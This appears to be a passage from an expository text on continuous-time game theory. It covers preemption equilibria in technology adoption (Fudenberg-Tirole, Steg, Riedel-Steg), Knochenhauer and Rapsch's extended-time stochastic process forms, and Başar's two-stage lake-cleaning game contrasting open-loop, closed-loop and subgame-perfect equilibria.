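Fudenberg and Tirole mainly study two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Let $L(t)$ be the payoff to a firm that adopts first, alone, at time $t$, $F(t)$ the payoff to the other firm, which follows at its best later time, and $M(t)$ the payoff to each firm if both adopt at $t$.

For example, let $L(t) = t$, $F(t) = 1$ and $M(t) = 0$ for times up to 2. Before time 1 it is better to follow, and after time 1 it is better to lead. A firm that waits past time 1 risks the other adopting first, which is a reason to adopt at time 1. But the leader's payoff is still rising then, so a firm will adopt at time 1 only if that risk is great enough.

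*On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) shows why ordinary mixed strategies can't create this danger. Suppose a firm waits from $t$ to $t + dt$. It gains $dt$ if it still becomes the leader, but it loses $t - 1$ if the other firm adopts in the meantime. To remove the gain from waiting, the other firm must adopt at a rate of at least $1/(t-1)$. The integral of this rate from time 1 to any later time is infinite, so the other firm is certain to adopt at time 1 itself. If both firms do this, they adopt together and get 0.

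Riedel and Steg find a related gap in several well-known models of investment under uncertainty, including one by Helen Weeds. In these models, one firm invests when leading becomes attractive, and the other invests much later, when the market has grown. This may be the outcome, but the second firm can't be planning to wait that long whatever the first does, because the first would then wait too and earn a higher payoff. The equilibrium requires a credible threat that the second firm will invest almost at once if the first delays, and the models don't include one.

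Fudenberg and Tirole add the missing threat with a second function, $\alpha(t)$. It gives the probability that a firm adopts in each of infinitely many rounds that all take place at time $t$. If the two firms' probabilities are $x$ and $y$, the first firm ends up leading alone with probability

$$\frac{x(1-y)}{x+y-xy},$$

and they adopt together with probability $xy/(x+y-xy)$. To keep the other firm indifferent between adopting and following, a firm must choose $\alpha$ so that $(1-\alpha)L + \alpha M = F$, which gives

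$$\alpha(t) = \frac{L(t)-F(t)}{L(t)-M(t)}.$$

In the dollar game this is $(1-0)/(1+1) = 1/2$, as before. In the adoption example it is $(t-1)/t$. If neither firm has adopted by time 1.5, each adopts with probability 1/3 per round. Each firm then leads alone with probability 2/5, and both adopt at once with probability 1/5. A firm's expected payoff is therefore $\frac25\cdot 1.5 + \frac25\cdot 1 = 1$, the same as the follower's payoff, so a firm gains nothing by waiting past time 1.

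At time 1, $\alpha$ is 0. The probability of a collision is $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, which *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) interprets as the cost of preemption, and it vanishes as $\alpha$ goes to 0. Only one firm therefore adopts at time 1. Each firm is the adopter with probability 1/2, and both get 1. In this sense, the threat of preemption equalises the firms' payoffs. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the result doesn't extend in general to markets with more than two firms.

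Steg formally linked Fudenberg and Tirole's preemption equilibrium to discrete time. If the firms can adopt only at times on a grid, the adoption game has exactly one symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium. As the grid becomes finer, the outcomes of this equilibrium converge to those of the preemption equilibrium, and the adoption probabilities in the first few periods after any time $t$ converge to $\alpha(t)$.

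Other continuous-time equilibria have no such counterpart. When a late joint adoption pays at least as much as leading early, the firms can agree on a late date and keep to it, because adopting slightly before the other brings almost no extra profit. On a grid, the early firm has the market to itself for at least one period, so each firm has a reason to move one period before the agreed date, then two periods before it, and so on until the agreement unravels. Steg notes that late adoption survives on a grid as an ε-equilibrium, so the difference between the two models comes from very small gains.

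### Subgames that start at random times

With random demand or prices, a firm may plan to invest when a price first reaches 100. To test this plan, we need to know what the firm would do at that moment if it failed to invest. It isn't enough to specify a plan for every fixed date. If the price follows Brownian motion, the probability that it first reaches 100 at any given date is zero, so we would have to piece the plan together from uncountably many events of probability zero.

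Riedel and Steg therefore let a subgame start at every stopping time. This is a random time whose arrival the players can recognise when it happens, such as the first time the price reaches 100. (The last time it does so is not a stopping time, because recognising it requires knowledge of the future.) For each stopping time $\vartheta$, a player has a distribution $G^\vartheta$ over the remaining time and an intensity $\alpha^\vartheta$. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires best responses in all these subgames, given what the players know at $\vartheta$. The plans must also agree wherever two stopping times coincide, and they must fit together by Bayes' rule. For $\vartheta \le \vartheta' \le t$,

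$$G^{\vartheta}(t) = G^{\vartheta}(\vartheta'-) + \left(1 - G^{\vartheta}(\vartheta'-)\right) G^{\vartheta'}(t),$$

where $G^{\vartheta}(\vartheta'-)$ is the probability of having stopped before $\vartheta'$.

Riedel and Steg also had to change how each firm's probability of leading is calculated when both intensities start from zero. If $x$ and $y$ go to zero with $x = y$, the first firm leads with probability 1/2, but with $y = 2x$ the probability is 1/3. Fudenberg and Tirole required the intensities to be smooth enough to determine the ratio, which is too restrictive when payoffs fluctuate like Brownian motion. Riedel and Steg instead take the average of the highest and lowest limiting probabilities, and show that players can't gain by deliberately making the limit ambiguous.

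This gives the threat of preemption a rigorous form, but it leaves out part of what a dynamic game normally describes. Knochenhauer and Rapsch, in *Stochastic Process Forms in Vertically Extended Continuous Time*, call the approach a "stacked strategic form" because it has a separate strategic form for each subgame. In this form, a strategy is a large family of plans, and the modeller must separately require them to fit together. In an extensive form, a strategy is one complete plan, so its parts in different subgames agree automatically. The stacked model also calculates payoffs directly from strategies, without recording who did what. Rounds within a single moment are only implicit, so players can't reconsider after the first one. The formulas for the odds, already awkward for two players, would become harder with more.

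### Extra instants above each moment

Knochenhauer and Rapsch make these rounds part of the time axis. An instant is a pair $(t, \beta)$, where $t$ is a real time and $\beta$ is a position in a queue at that time. The positions are 0, 1, 2 and so on, then $w$, which comes after all the whole numbers, then $w+1$, and on through all the countable ordinals, which are the positions that can occur in a countable well-ordered queue. The instant $(t,\beta)$ comes before $(u,\gamma)$ if $t < u$, or if $t = u$ and $\beta < \gamma$.

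The motivating example has two players, Alice and Bob, who can each stop once. On the $n$-th grid, they can act at times $0, 2^{-n}, 2\cdot 2^{-n}$ and so on. Alice stops at her second opportunity, at time $2^{-n}$, and Bob at his third, at time $2\cdot 2^{-n}$. On every grid, Bob can see that Alice has stopped before he stops himself.

As $n$ grows, both stopping times go to 0. In ordinary continuous time, Alice's and Bob's paths then have the same limit, in which each player is still active at time 0 and has already stopped at every later time. This limit loses the order of their moves and has no moment at which either of them stops. In extended time, Alice stops at $(0,1)$ and Bob at $(0,2)$.

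Knochenhauer and Rapsch call this kind of limit tilting convergence. As the grid points after $t$ crowd together, we can picture the row they form turning upright above $t$. Suppose each grid contains the previous one and the gaps between points shrink to zero. If $\xi^n$ describes what a player does on grid $n$, the limit is

$$\xi(t,\beta) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \xi^n\left(\text{grid point number } \beta \text{ from } t \text{ onwards}\right),$$

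counting from 0, for as many positions as the grid points fill above $t$. Beyond those positions the action no longer changes.

The limit depends on the grids as well as the behaviour. If the grids had infinitely many decision times before $2^{-n}$, Alice's stopping at time $2^{-n}$ would converge to $(0,w)$ instead of $(0,1)$, because she would have passed up infinitely many chances to stop. A limit may also fail to exist. Suppose a third player, Carol, stops at her second opportunity on odd-numbered grids and at her fifth on even-numbered ones. Her stopping time also goes to 0, but whether she stops before or after Bob is undefined in the limit.

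### A game form without a tree

The stochastic process form keeps the usual parts of a dynamic game but replaces the tree with random processes in extended time. An outcome consists of an action process, which records the players' actions, and a state process, which records what matters for payoffs and what players may observe. In a timing game, both processes record which players are still active.

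A strategy for player $i$ is a function $s_i(t, \omega, h)$ that gives an action for each extended instant $t$, exogenous scenario $\omega$ and path $h$ of the state, using only what the player knows at $t$. An information set consists of a possibly random time at which the player can reconsider and a class of state processes that the player can't tell apart up to that time. These information sets don't form a tree. The form is well-posed if, from every such starting point, each strategy profile leads to exactly one state process, ignoring differences of probability zero.

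Knochenhauer and Rapsch prove that their timing game is well-posed. It allows any finite number of players, who may receive different news about the scenario and each have a private random number. Each player chooses between staying active and stopping, and can't undo a decision to stop. Two conditions on strategies do most of the work:

1. A player can react to news about the scenario at the same instant, but to another player's move only at a later instant, which may belong to the same real time.
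2. A player who is still staying active at the upper end of the queue above $t$ must stay active for some positive amount of real time afterwards.

Without the first condition, two players who each planned to do whatever the other was doing at that instant could both stop or both stay. The second rules out plans to stop "as soon as possible after $t$" that name no instant, the kind of plan that left continuous-time strategies without an outcome. In the main version of the theorem, a single countable ordinal also limits the length of the queue above every real time. This limit still allows infinitely many reactions at one moment, whereas Stinchcombe's earlier conditions for ordinary continuous time allowed only finitely many.

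The second condition restricts strategies because of what a player will do later, a kind of restriction Rapsch criticised in other continuous-time models. Knochenhauer and Rapsch consider it weak here, since a player who wants to react quickly can use the whole queue above $t$ to do so. They also present the model only as a limit of extensive forms, not as an extensive form itself.

### The symmetric equilibrium and the histories it leaves out

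In Knochenhauer and Rapsch's version of the dollar game, the players must wait for a referee's whistle, which comes at a random time $\tau$. If anyone grabs the dollar before the whistle, both players pay 1. After the whistle, the dollar is worth 1 to player 1 and $\eta_t > 0$ to player 2, who uses another currency. The value $\eta_t$ changes continuously over time. If both grab at the same instant, each pays 1 in their own currency. At each time $t$, the players can act at $(t,0), (t,1), (t,2)$ and so on, and then at $(t,w)$. If the first grab comes at $(t,w)$, both players get 0.

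Both players wait for the whistle. From then on, at each instant $(t,n)$ where $n$ is a whole number, player 1 grabs with probability $\eta_t/(1+\eta_t)$ and player 2 grabs with probability 1/2. Each probability makes the other player indifferent between grabbing and waiting. If $\eta = 3$, player 1 grabs with probability 3/4, although the dollar is worth less to player 1. Player 1 then grabs alone with probability 3/7, player 2 grabs alone with probability 1/7, and they collide with probability 3/7, so each player's expected payoff is still 0.

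For stochastic extensive forms, Rapsch defines an equilibrium by two requirements. Each player's strategy must be a best response at every information set, given the player's beliefs there, which Rapsch calls dynamic rationality. Each player's tastes must also stay the same, and beliefs at different information sets must fit each other and the strategies. Knochenhauer and Rapsch adapt this concept but let the modeller choose the information sets at which to check for best responses. The theorem is that, with suitable beliefs, this pair of strategies is an equilibrium on all of a player's information sets that contain a history independent of the opponent's private random number. Nobody grabs before the whistle, and with probability 1 both players have tried to grab by some instant $(\tau,n)$ with $n$ finite. When $\eta = 1$, each of the three outcomes has probability 1/3. The outcome is also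 a tilting limit of outcomes on ordinary grids.

This covers more situations than the stacked approach, because players can reconsider at $(t,1)$ after nobody has grabbed at $(t,0)$. It still restricts histories, because of how the players randomise. Each player turns a private random number into a sequence of independent draws, one for each position $n$, and uses the same sequence above every real time. Fresh independent draws at every real time would be too irregular to form a process measurable in time.

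At a history outside the tested family, a player's strategy may not be a best response. Let the whistle come at time 0, let $\eta = 1$, and call the players Alice and Bob. Suppose Bob grabs at $(0,0)$ if his first draw is below 1/2, and otherwise nobody grabs before time 1. If Bob is still active at time 1, Alice can infer that his first draw was at least 1/2. He will use the same draw at $(1,0)$, so he will not grab there. Alice could take the dollar for certain, but her strategy has her grab with probability only 1/2, so it is not a best response at this information set. Knochenhauer and Rapsch suggest that covering such cases would require a more general kind of random object than a process, and leave this to future work.

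### Plans that ignore what has happened

In a differential game, players influence a state, such as a stock of fish or the level of a pollutant, whose rate of change depends on their current actions. An open-loop strategy fixes a player's actions as a function of time, and possibly of exogenous news, but not of what the players have done. A closed-loop strategy can also respond to how the state has evolved so far.

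*Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory* (Başar, 2026) revisits a two-stage game from 1974 that shows the difference without continuous time. We can picture it as two towns cleaning a lake that starts with 28 units of pollution. In the first year, town 1 removes $a$ units and town 2 removes $b$, which leaves $y = 28 - a - b$. In the second year, only town 1 can act, and it removes $c$, which leaves $z = y - c$. Town 1 wants to minimise $z^2 + a^2 + c^2$, and town 2 wants to minimise $z^2 + b^2$.

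If both towns fix their amounts in advance, each does best by setting every amount it controls equal to $z$. Then $z = 28 - 3z$, so the open-loop equilibrium is $a = b = c = z = 7$.

Now suppose town 2 removes nothing, so that $y = 21$. Under its plan, town 1 would remove 7 units in the second year, for a remaining cost of $14^2 + 7^2 = 245$. Removing half of what it finds, 10.5 units, would lower that cost to 220.5. So if town 1 can see the lake, it will abandon the plan. If town 2 foresees this, it will remove only 4.2 units, which cuts its own cost from 98 to 88.2. The open-loop equilibrium depends on town 1's empty threat not to make up for any shortfall.

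Subgame perfection requires $c = y/2$ for every $y$. The first-year choices are then $a = 8$ and $b = 4$. Town 1's cost rises from 147 to 192, so a binding plan would have saved it 45.

Closed-loop strategies are not enough to remove empty threats, because they also let a player threaten to respond badly. Başar found uncountably many Nash equilibria in this game. In one family, town 1 plans to remove

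$$c = \frac{y}{2} - k\,(y^2 - \bar y^2),$$

where $\bar y$ is the level that the lake reaches in equilibrium. The second term is zero on the equilibrium path, so town 1 never bears its cost. With $k = 7/32$ and $\bar y = 8$, town 2 removes 16 units in the first year. If it left the lake at 12 instead of 8, town 1 would respond by adding 11.5 units of pollution. That would cost town 1 about 685 in the second year, compared with 72 for the best response.

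| Equilibrium | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Left at the end | Cost to town 1 | Cost to town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 147 | 98 |
| Closed-loop with the threat to pollute | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 272 |
| Subgame perfect ($k = 0$) | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 80 |

Başar's remedy was to add a small random disturbance that can take the state to any level. Since any state can then occur in the second year, planning a bad response to some of them makes Town 1 worse off in expectation, and only the subgame-perfect equilibrium remains as the disturbance shrinks to zero. Selten's trembling hand works in a similar way, but uses players' mistakes instead of noise in the lake. Başar submitted his paper in August 1974, a month before Selten.

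The open-loop plan contains an empty threat only if town 1 can measure the lake in the second year. If it can't, the town is in the same position as the incumbent that sends sealed orders, and removing 7 units is optimal given what it expects town 2 to do. In Knochenhauer and Rapsch's framework, the two cases have different information structures and therefore different information sets. Their framework includes differential games, but they assume that every strategy profile in these games leads to a unique state process. They prove this for timing games.

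Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model of technology adoption has the same weakness as the open-loop plan for the lake. As Steg points out, its firms commit to adoption dates in advance. If a rival adopts first, a firm still keeps to its own date, even though it would do better to postpone.
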